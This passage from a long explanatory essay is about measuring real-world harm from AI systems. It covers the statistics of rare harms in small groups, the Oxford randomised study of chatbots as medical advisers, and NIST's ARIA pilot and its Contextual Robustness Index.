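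The scheme has no obvious place for a patient taking a wrong dose tonight, which is neither an output nor a long-term consequence. To count harm, it is more useful to separate the output from whatever happens to a person, however soon. Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and harm. A hazard is a condition in which some property of a system is outside its safe range, so that harm could follow, and harm is what people then suffer.

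Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, applied this distinction to 791 measures of ethical qualities collected from 257 computing papers. About 57 percent of the measures concerned the model, 43 percent its output, and 25 percent the interaction between user and output (a measure could fall into more than one category). Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm users experienced. For example, one measure gives the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It identifies a hazard but doesn't show whether anyone read the sentences or how they affected the people who did.

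Only 27 percent of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result. For the rest, a reader cannot tell which values should cause concern. Rismani and colleagues also found no discussion of using the measures for long-term monitoring, except in a few papers on energy use and emissions, so most of this work is of little use for detecting a decline.

The measures covered harms unevenly. Interpersonal harms, which include loss of privacy and of control, accounted for 29 percent of the measures, but none concerned violence that technology makes easier. Only 7 percent concerned systems that work worse for some groups, which is the interpreter's complaint. The collection ended in February 2024 and covered computing venues, so it leaves out most research on current chatbots. It also leaves out clinical journals, where studies more often follow patients to an outcome.

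### Turning a setting into things to measure

In three linked proposals, overlapping groups of researchers try to start from the harm instead. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) begin with what people in a setting worry about. They turn each worry into a construct (a defined concept that can be measured only indirectly) and then into indicators.

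Their example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI tool to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers. Someone asks whether staff will rely on the tool too much and lose critical skills, and the evaluators name the construct "over-reliance". The evaluators then describe a plausible route from output to outcome, in which screeners short of time trust whoever is at the top of the list. This suggests what to record, such as how often screeners override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they see the tool's summary before the application itself. A document called the Context Brief holds all this, along with what remains unknown.

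The outcome depends heavily on who takes part. The sample brief lists screeners, a hiring manager and an operations representative as stakeholders but omits applicants, although an earlier step in the same example includes them among the affected groups. Holmes and colleagues also allow a language model to stand in for stakeholders who are difficult to contact directly, though they add that informal knowledge usually has to come from people. The temptation to use a model instead will be greatest for the communities that are hardest to reach.

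The second proposal, *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a 2026 conference, makes context specification the first of six stages, followed by design, trials, analysis, discussion of the results with stakeholders, and monitoring. In its classroom example, a school worries that teachers will defer to a chatbot. Evaluators recruit teachers with different levels of experience and count how often they check AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes. They compare these counts with students' quiz results, and later watch for changes at the level of the student, classroom, school and district. Evaluators can also recruit people who do not use AI, because the effects can reach them too. An unchecked quiz is a hazard, while the harm would be something that students failed to learn, so the method's value depends on whether evaluators actually link teachers'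 checking to students' results.

The third is the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Schwartz and Waters plan a "testing sandbox" in which large remote panels work through set scenarios with commercial AI systems and report what they did with the output. A "metrics hub" would turn the records into six families of indicators: use, task patterns, access for different groups, signs of risk, value to organisations, and wider social effects. They want to improve on figures such as an "11% hallucination rate", which does not specify 11 percent of what, or for whom. The sandbox would not produce field data, because participants would work on stand-in tasks.

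None of the three proposals has produced results. The rail operator is hypothetical and the classroom is an illustration. Schwartz and Waters have not yet fixed the formulas for FRAME's indicators, and Virginia State University's *FRAME* page describes aims and infrastructure but lists no findings. The proposals are useful guides to what an evaluator should ask, but it is still unknown whether a Context Brief leads to better predictions of harm than a benchmark score does.

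### Rare harms in small groups

Even a well-defined harm may be too rare to count. Suppose that *n* uses of a system pass without harm. If the true rate is *p* and the uses are independent, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If no harm occurs in n independent uses, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The rate could still be as high as 1 percent after 300 uses without harm, and nearly 10 percent after 30.

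The bound is often too low because uses are rarely independent. In the Brazilian part of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's profile analysis, 107 people accounted for 2,772 conversations, about 26 each. If the correlation between one person's conversations were 0.1, those 2,772 would carry as much information as roughly 2,772/(1 + 25 × 0.1) = 792 independent ones. If no harm had occurred in any of them, the upper bound would be 0.38 percent instead of 0.11 percent. The bound also assumes that someone notices every harm. If the clinic learns of only one harm in ten, the bound is ten times higher, and the share of harms it learns of can differ between groups.

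Comparing two rates takes many more people. To have an 80 percent chance (the power) of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the two-sided 5 percent level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 2 and 1 percent, that is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people in each group. One group would then have around 46 harms and the other 23. The clinic's 9 and 5 admissions in 600 conversations differ by about one standard error, so they don't confirm or refute the interpreter's complaint.

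If a community makes up 2 percent of users, an evaluator who waits for 2,300 members to turn up needs about 116,000 users. Recruiting through community organisations avoids most of that. Comparing the community with all other users, as *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does for each subgroup, also reduces the number of members needed, because the larger group's rate is known quite precisely. About 1,550 members are then enough if the community has the higher rate, though waiting for that many still takes some 78,000 users.

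Testing many groups increases the required sample size again, because some groups will differ by chance. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten groups, the level falls from 5 to 0.5 percent, and the required sample size for equal groups rises from 2,300 to about 3,900. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a level of 0.5 percent or stricter in any case, partly because early studies in a young field tend to exaggerate effects.

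Audits often fall far short of such numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a five-point difference in error rates requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 subgroups was that large. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

Finding no statistically significant difference for a small group is weak evidence that the group is safe. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) separates how badly a group is affected from how easily a test can detect the effect. The paper studies disagreement between models, but the same distinction applies to harm. In its simulations, an index that ignored statistical power always ranked a small, badly affected group above a large, barely affected one, while an index that included power did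 so in 94 percent of runs.

Evaluators who cannot find more people can borrow information from related groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) does this for categories such as task types, combining the few available labels with predictions and results from other categories. Applied to communities, the method can understate harm where it is unusually common. Suppose 5 of a community's 50 members come to harm, a rate of 10 percent, while the overall rate is 2 percent. If the model gives the overall rate the weight of 100 observations, the estimate becomes (5 + 2)/(50 + 100), or 4.7 percent. Such estimates are usually more accurate on average but least accurate for the group that really is different, so evaluators should publish the raw count as well.

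### Harm compared with what

The harm that a system causes is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes the second part (the counterfactual), and evaluators have to choose what "without it" means. The clinic's tool may look harmful compared with the nurses' phone line. If the clinic would have closed the line anyway to save money, the tool may look beneficial compared with no advice at night. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have no such comparison. A high-risk reply in a town without a doctor might be better or worse than what a neighbour or a search engine would have suggested.

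The problem is easier to see when a clinic ranks patients, because someone always comes last. The patient who waited four months was worse off only if she would have been seen sooner under the old system. If the number of appointments stayed the same, someone else probably waited less, and the average wait may not have changed. The clinic can detect the harm only by comparing waits for particular groups under both systems.

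*Reality Check* recommends that stakeholders identify counterfactuals, but Schwartz and colleagues define these as what might happen without the evaluation, rather than without the AI system. The design stage in *CIRCLE* includes comparison groups, which come closer to capturing the latter. Random assignment is the most reliable way to estimate the average outcome without the system, though it cannot show what would have happened to any one person.

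Showing that a system harms one community more than others is harder still. The evaluator has to estimate the difference the system makes inside the community and outside it, then compare the two. This splits the sample into four equal groups instead of two, which doubles the variance of each difference, and subtracting one difference from the other doubles it again. Detecting an effect of the same size therefore takes about four times the total sample, even when the community makes up half of it.

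### Adding unlike harms

Suppose that, per 10,000 uses, tool A leads to 2 avoidable hospital admissions and 50 disclosures of private information, and tool B leads to 5 admissions and 10 disclosures. If an admission counts as much as *w* disclosures, the total harm is 2*w* + 50 for A and 5*w* + 10 for B. The totals are equal when *w* is about 13, so A is preferable if *w* is higher and B if it is lower. More data on the two tools would not determine the right *w*. A patient who could lose his job if his diagnosis were disclosed may reasonably choose a different *w* from the clinic's.

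Rating scales also contain such judgments, though less visibly. If an evaluator multiplies likelihood by severity, each scored from 1 to 7, a near-certain nuisance (7 × 1) gets the same result as a remote chance of death (1 × 7). Kempermann and colleagues also score the adequacy of safeguards, and their rule for combining the scores is both a technical choice and a value judgment. An evaluator can at least publish the separate rates beside the total, state the weights, and show whether the ranking holds under other plausible weights. Members of the affected community can help set the weights.

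### Privacy against disaggregation

Reporting harm by group requires recording who belongs to which group. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the hidden risk in fitness advice only by compiling health profiles, and warn that a product that used such profiles as a safeguard would read and retain more personal information. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control. Some people also have good reason not to say which group they belong to. An undocumented migrant may leave the question blank, and the clinic's figures for migrants will then omit some of those most at risk.

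Published results can expose people even when the records are secure. If the clinic reports that one of its three Dari-speaking patients had an emergency psychiatric admission, neighbours may guess who it was. Hiding all counts below ten would protect the patient, but it would also remove the community from the table. Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each count so that the result reveals little about any individual. At a fairly strict setting (ε = 0.5), the noise has a standard deviation of √2/0.5, or about 2.8. That hardly matters for a count of 500, but a true count of 2 can easily come out as 0 or 5, and the noise would hide a doubling from 2 to 4.

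In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz and colleagues propose collecting only the data that a stated purpose requires for monitoring. This limits surveillance, but the clinic cannot later detect harm to a group if it never recorded who belonged to it. FRAME would avoid using organisations' private records by recreating their workflows for panels of, for example, qualified nurses, but the panels could not show how many patients had been harmed. A more promising arrangement for the clinic might be an independent body that holds the group data, checks the rates and publishes only what is safe to release.

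### Standard measures and local ones

Standard measures let small communities pool their data into a large enough sample. Twenty clinics with 116 interpreted patients each could together supply one of the two groups of 2,300, but only if they all count the same event over the same number of days. A fixed definition also prevents an operator from choosing the most flattering indicator after seeing the results. NIST is trying to make results comparable across models through a programme called AITE. According to CDO Magazine, NIST will supply common datasets, scoring methods and metrics, and will keep the test data out of training.

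NIST is also working on the opposite approach. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), its draft from August, starts from the view that uses of AI vary too much for one assessment to fit all of them. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments from their own objectives. The clinic's indicator shows why this may be necessary. Emergency admissions within three days are a sensible measure in a city, but where the nearest hospital is a day's journey away, a low count may mean that people stayed at home and got worse.

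In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz and colleagues promise evidence that is comparable across sites and still sensitive to local context. This is difficult because sites can measure the same construct on different scales. Over-reliance might mean unchecked quizzes at a school and unchallenged rankings at a rail operator, so rates of 30 and 20 percent would not show which had the bigger problem. The strongest candidates for standard definitions are exposure and a few severe outcomes, such as deaths and emergency admissions, because these outcomes are rare enough that sites need to pool their data. Local indicators can then cover what the standard ones miss. The remote clinic could report its admissions in the standard form and also phone a sample of patients after three days to ask how they are.

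## Controlled tests with human participants

In a controlled experiment, researchers give participants the same task, randomly assign them to work with or without an AI system, and compare the results. The cases are usually invented, so researchers can run the test before release without endangering anyone. The drawback is that participants are not working on their own problems.

### The Oxford experiment on medical advice

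*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports a user study of language models as a source of medical advice for the public. The University of Oxford's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), describes it as the largest such study so far. Raman and colleagues used this experiment for their breakdown of assumptions.

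Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that begin at home, from hay fever and a common cold to gallstones and bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios include irrelevant details, since real patients also have to work out what matters. The doctors revised the texts until they agreed on the right course of action, which could be self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

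Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, and matched each group to the national population. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined being the patient in each scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as right if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. Each participant completed at most two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

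The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Alone: names a relevant condition | Alone: chooses the right course | With a participant: mentions a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent.

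Participants who used the models were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so if a third of the models' users succeeded, about 47 percent of the control group would. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43 percent of all answers on this question were right, against 20 percent for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

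The fall from 95 to 34 percent, the figure people usually quote, is for naming conditions, and a patient can go to the right place without knowing the name. On the course of action, the models alone were right little more than half the time, so the fall was much smaller. The scoring also favours long answers, because one matching condition was enough. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a language model asked for all relevant conditions will usually list several, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem, since people wrote the answers in every group, and it is more useful to anyone deciding whether to offer such a tool.

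People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they did no better on the task. A clinic that relied on a satisfaction survey would have wrongly concluded that the model helped.

### What went wrong in the conversations

As in Raman and colleagues' breakdown, part of the loss came before the model gave a useful answer and part after it.

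Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a side issue, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia", and explained that instead. One model recommended that a participant in the UK call an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency line.

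Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, it advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which points to bleeding around the brain. But the symptoms both described can also mean meningitis, so the first participant needed urgent care too.

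Even when a model gave the right answer, participants had trouble recognizing it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some participants judged the model's answers by their tone, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others steered the model with narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Some conversations went well, including one in which Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and the participant corrected it.

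A developer could address several of these faults, for example by having the model ask about the location and onset of pain before it answers and put the most urgent possibility first. Bean and colleagues did not test whether any such change would help.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Recruiting human participants takes time, so a developer would like a quicker test that predicts how participants will do. Bean and colleagues tried two. For one, they took 236 questions about the same medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on them with its users' results in the matching scenario. The exam scores were nearly always higher than the users' results and largely uncorrelated with them. In several scenarios, a model answered more than 80 percent of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20 percent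 of its users got the scenario right.

For the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o and told it to play a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time, well above the human results.

The gap between simulated patients' scores and people's scores varied across scenarios, so a developer could not correct the test's optimism by subtracting a constant. If the gap were constant, a scenario in which simulated patients scored 10 points higher would also be one in which people scored 10 points higher, a slope of 1. For the course of action, the slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. Each slope comes from only ten scenarios and has a margin of error between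 0.25 and 0.51, so there could be a modest relationship, but not one with a slope close to 1.

The explanation may lie in the simulated patients' instructions, which were to use everyday language, keep their messages short and invent no symptoms. A language model can follow these with the whole scenario in view. It processes every word of the reply and can easily copy the right condition into its answer. Real participants skimmed, forgot and guessed, each in a different way. The simulated patients all used the same model and instructions, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right course either every time or never. Simulations that imitate human omissions might do better.

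### Newer models and other users

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are old models, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, though they doubt that higher benchmark scores will automatically help real users. No exact replication with a current model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest is trial NCT07250516 (listed on Syfrah, a website with copies of trial records). Its researchers randomly assign lay people to use the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and compare each person's decisions with their first guesses. The researchers do not seem to have published results yet.

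There is some evidence on newer products, but it lacks either lay users or a comparison with no AI. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The product recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. No lay users took part, so conversation problems cannot explain these errors, and a patient who described the emergency accurately and followed the advice could still have come to harm.

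*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, from October 2026, offered 5,960 US adults a conversation in the Google Health app to prepare for a doctor's visit. Some got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others got one of two versions of an assistant that led them through set steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient's health, and about as safe. The people who had them more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This suggests that a chatbot's design affects how much users get out of it. But the study had no group without AI, and it surveyed people straight after the conversation, so it measured how prepared they felt before they saw the doctor. The Oxford participants who recommended GPT-4o are a reason to be cautious about such self-reports.

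Medical training may also change the result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. Medical students know which symptoms to type in and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, steps that many Oxford participants had trouble with.

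Training is evidently not always enough. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial of simulated emergencies, teams with a model were neither faster nor more accurate than teams without one. In 3 of 18 scenarios, every team that used the model chose a wrong answer. Members of those teams also talked to each other less and often left the decision to the model. Time pressure and teamwork may explain the difference from the rheumatology trial, though both studies are small.

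An experiment can also test whether users notice errors by deliberately including some. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), researchers gave 46 doctors a model's help with questions about skin conditions, without telling them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. Across 736 paired decisions, the help raised the doctors' overall accuracy but also led them to accept false answers, which average accuracy alone would not have revealed. A clinic that copied this design could learn how often its nurses catch the tool's mistakes, something it cannot learn from the override rate in its logs.

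### Microsoft's diagnostic system against physicians

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) seems to contradict the Oxford results. In a study in Science, Microsoft had its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians work through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

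Both results can be correct because the studies measured different things. Microsoft compared doctors with an AI that made the diagnosis itself, while Bean and colleagues compared people who had a chatbot with people who had a search engine, and the participants made the decisions. Microsoft's cases also involved no lay user who might forget to mention that the pain began suddenly, or who had to understand the diagnosis and decide to act on it. Microsoft's study therefore leaves out most of the gap between system and user, one of the three gaps between a benchmark and outcomes. It does test whether a system asks for missing information, which a static exam cannot test and which the Oxford models needed to do more often. A system that questions patients as effectively as MAI-DxO questions a simulated case might help more of them reach the right decision, but establishing that would require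 an experiment with patients.

Simulated cases do not give a stable ranking of AI and doctors. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had resident physicians and language models question the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The physicians were right in 48 percent of cases and took about 7 turns on average, while the models were right in 27 percent and took about 12. The cases, AI systems and doctors all differed from Microsoft's, so the two results do not refute each other, but it is risky to repeat either as a general statement about AI and doctors. *MedRoundsQA* recommends simulated patients as a cheap step before costly human studies. This is a reasonable way to find obvious faults, provided that developers do not treat a pass as a substitute for the human study.

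### NIST's ARIA pilot

Oxford's design produces a success rate for one kind of task. Through its ARIA programme, NIST has tried to build a method that works for many kinds of application and shows where their risks lie. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven applications.

The pilot had three scenarios, each standing in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, an application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. NIST explains in its instructions to testers that spoilers represent other content an application should withhold, such as personal data or dangerous information. Meal Planner, in which an application has to respect a person's diet, represents risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. Pathfinder is about travel plans and represents the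 risk that a model confidently states something false.

NIST tested applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer runs a fixed list of prompts to check that the application does what its developer promises. For Meal Planner, the prompts ask for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then for meals that suit a vegetarian, cost under 50 dollars, or are safe for someone with a nut allergy or someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to put an allergen in a recipe. Withholding information it is supposed to give also breaks the rules, so a developer cannot get a good score by making the application refuse everything. In field testing, people use the application as they normally might, for as long as they like, and then fill in a questionnaire.

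Model testing is essentially a small benchmark, so ARIA compares a benchmark with human use of the same application. The red teamers and field testers rated their own experience. Annotators then read the conversations from all levels and answered set questions, such as whether the application had broken a rule or given outdated information.

### How the Contextual Robustness Index works

NIST combines these ratings in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Contextual robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. The index converts each rating to a number from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, and combines the numbers in a tree. Within each testing level, ratings on the same question combine into a question score, the question scores combine into one score for annotators and one for users, and those two combine into a score for the level.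 The scores for the three levels then combine into an overall score for validity and reliability, the only trustworthiness characteristic in the pilot.

Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. The tree lets a reader trace the overall score back to the ratings behind it. NIST published example scores for three applications. The last row here is the plain average of the three testing levels and does not come from NIST.

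| Risk score, 0 to 10 | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| – annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| – red teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| – annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| – field testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall score (CoRIx) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
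| Average of the three levels | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

In each column, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels:

*CoRIx* = max(model testing, red teaming, field testing)

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the mathematics of such trees, confirms that this is the rule. It comes from red teaming for Pathfinder, field testing for TV Spoilers and model testing for Meal Planner. NIST warns against comparing the columns because the applications had different tasks.

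An average across the levels would hide the worst one. Meal Planner would get 4.16, the same as an application with a moderate 4.16 at every level, and a developer might not look for the serious trouble in model testing. An average would also hide differences in how the levels rank. For TV Spoilers, the fixed prompts used in model testing gave the lowest risk and ordinary use the highest, while Meal Planner showed the reverse. A buyer who saw only the model testing scores would have been too optimistic about TV Spoilers and perhaps too pessimistic about Meal Planner.

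Taking the maximum can also hide a decline. If an update made Meal Planner much worse in ordinary use, raising its field testing score from 2.80 to 6.20, the overall score would stay at 6.30. An operator who tracked only the overall score would miss the decline, so the three levels need separate records.

The choice between median and mean lower in the tree also matters. NIST took the median of the question scores for field testers but the mean for annotators. Field testers' ratings of TV Spoilers gave scores of 5.00 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, 1.67 for accuracy and 0.00 for spoilers, with a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would lower the field testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46, below the red teaming score of 3.55. The overall score would then be 3.55, and the application's main weakness would seem to be adversarial attacks instead of ordinary use.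 Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know that the result depends on it.

The score of 0.00 for spoilers is also less reassuring than it looks, because annotators gave the same field tests a risk score of 3.26 for broken rules. In some of those cases, the application may have wrongly withheld information. But a person who has not seen a series may also be unable to recognise a spoiler, just as a patient may not recognise bad medical advice.

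### Why Meal Planner did worse on fixed prompts

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap between Meal Planner's 6.30 in model testing and the 2.03 from its field testers. Users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use.

The published scores make it unlikely that missed faults are the main reason for the gap. Annotators also read the field conversations and gave them 3.56, far below the 6.30 for the fixed prompts. They answered more questions about the field conversations, but on the five questions they answered for both, the average was 6.30 for the fixed prompts and 2.84 for the field conversations. Most of the gap therefore remains when annotators do all the judging.

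The prompts are odd. One asks for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", and another begins "Actually, this is what I meant", which makes sense only if the model remembers an earlier request. A field tester looking for a meal is less likely to write like this. But people do sometimes make dangerous requests, and 19 field testers may just not have made one. The fixed prompts could therefore have exposed a real fault even if they represent normal use poorly. Greenberg and colleagues add that the high scores come from small samples, so chance may have contributed.

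### Disagreement and uncertainty

Annotators often found it difficult to decide whether an application had broken a rule. Of 964 initial judgments, 185 were yes and 445 were no. In 111 cases the annotator could not tell, and in the other 223 the annotator did not answer because they had not identified a risk in the preceding question. NIST also lists 267 judgments made after calibration, a step to bring annotators' standards closer together. Of these, 49 were yes and 218 were no. The share of yes among the definite answers was 29 percent before calibration and 18 percent after. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole fall. Still, a rate of broken rules that can change by more than a third between two rounds of annotation is an unreliable basis for detecting a decline in an application.

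NIST's training presentation *ARIA Annotation* acknowledges that the method has to take assessors' subjectivity into account. Subjectivity also affected the ratings in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), for which two experts rated twelve of the Oxford conversations using a form designed for doctors' conversational skills. When a model failed to respond, one expert interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as "hostile" behaviour. More training might bring their ratings closer together, but they may also disagree about a chatbot's obligations to a patient.

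The item on superfluous content in the ARIA table shows another kind of weakness. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Because the applications had different tasks, such close scores suggest that the item reflected the procedure more than the applications.

The table has no margins of error. The user ratings came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. If the field testers' ratings of an application had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a guess, the standard error of their average would be at least 2.5/√19, or 0.57. The difference of 0.74 between red teaming and field testing for TV Spoilers could then easily be due to chance. Greenberg and colleagues say that, without better ways to handle uncertainty, the trees are better suited to describing models than to comparing them. They are considering bootstrapping,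 which estimates the margin of error by drawing repeated samples from the data.

Taking the maximum biases the overall score upward. Suppose all three levels are equally risky and each score has an independent standard error *s*. The highest of the three will on average be about 0.85*s* above the true value, because the rule always selects the score that happened to come out worst. With *s* = 0.57, the overall score is about 0.5 too high. If an operator repeated the test with 5 people per level instead of 19, *s* would rise to 1.12 and the bias to nearly 1. The operator would then probably record the system as half a point worse, even though it had not changed.

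In September 2026 NIST published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues. According to NIST's list of publications, it sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, which other organisations can use to plan their own. A clinic, for example, might test interpreted conversations about back pain instead of television spoilers. The results would not serve as approval to use a system, since NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed for oversight, reporting or certification.

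### Low stakes, stand-ins and missing communities

The Oxford participants earned £2.25 each and faced no consequences if they sent home an imaginary patient with a brain haemorrhage. A person in real pain would probably read the reply more carefully, or call a relative. Real patients can also answer questions that the scenario does not cover, such as whether it hurts more after a meal. But fear and pain can make patients do worse, and Bean and colleagues point out that their scenarios could not reproduce them. So it is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse than 34 percent. The comparison with the control group is somewhat more reliable, because both groups had equally little at stake, but patients might gain more from a chatbot than volunteers do if they are willing to ask it more questions. Only trials in clinics can show whether using a chatbot improves patients' health.

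ARIA's use of stand-ins also depends on the assumption that an application's behavior on the stand-in predicts its behavior on the real risk. An application that withholds television spoilers may still reveal a customer's address, and because developers often train models specifically to protect personal data and refuse dangerous requests, a model could do both and still reveal spoilers. Until NIST tests the same applications on both the stand-in and the real risk, the construct validity of the scenarios is uncertain, however carefully annotators score them.

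NIST's *ARIA Design Document* says that the programme should improve understanding of "how, when, and for whom" AI risks arise. The published scores are not broken down by group, so they do not show "for whom", and with at most 19 field testers per application a breakdown would mean little. The Oxford sample reflected the UK population but included only English speakers, which rules out most of the patients who need the clinic's interpreters. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have had about 13 members in the experiment and about 3 in each arm. Researchers can fix this by recruiting from the community in question, but that does not help with people affected by a system they do not use, such as the patient whom the clinic's tool ranks last, because these designs have no task for them.

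Cost is a weaker objection to such tests than developers might suggest. Payments to all 1,298 Oxford participants came to about £2,900, before platform fees and the doctors' time. A developer could afford to repeat the test after each major update. With 600 responses per round, of which about 44 percent are right, the smallest change that two rounds have an 80 percent chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.44 × 0.56/600) = 0.08

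or 8 percentage points. People also get better at using chatbots, which could mask a decline in the system. Giving each round its own control group can help to separate the two, but it raises the detectable change to about 11 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because most participants answered twice and there were only ten scenarios. For a community that makes up 5 percent of the sample, each round yields 30 responses, and even without the control groups its results would have to fall by about 36 points to have the same chance of showing up.

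## Field trials with real outcomes

In a field trial, researchers randomly assign people to do their ordinary jobs with or without an AI system, then compare the results for real patients, customers or projects. The Oxford experiment could not measure such outcomes because its patients were imaginary. Few field trials exist in medicine. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 19 of 4,609 studies of language models up to late 2025 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

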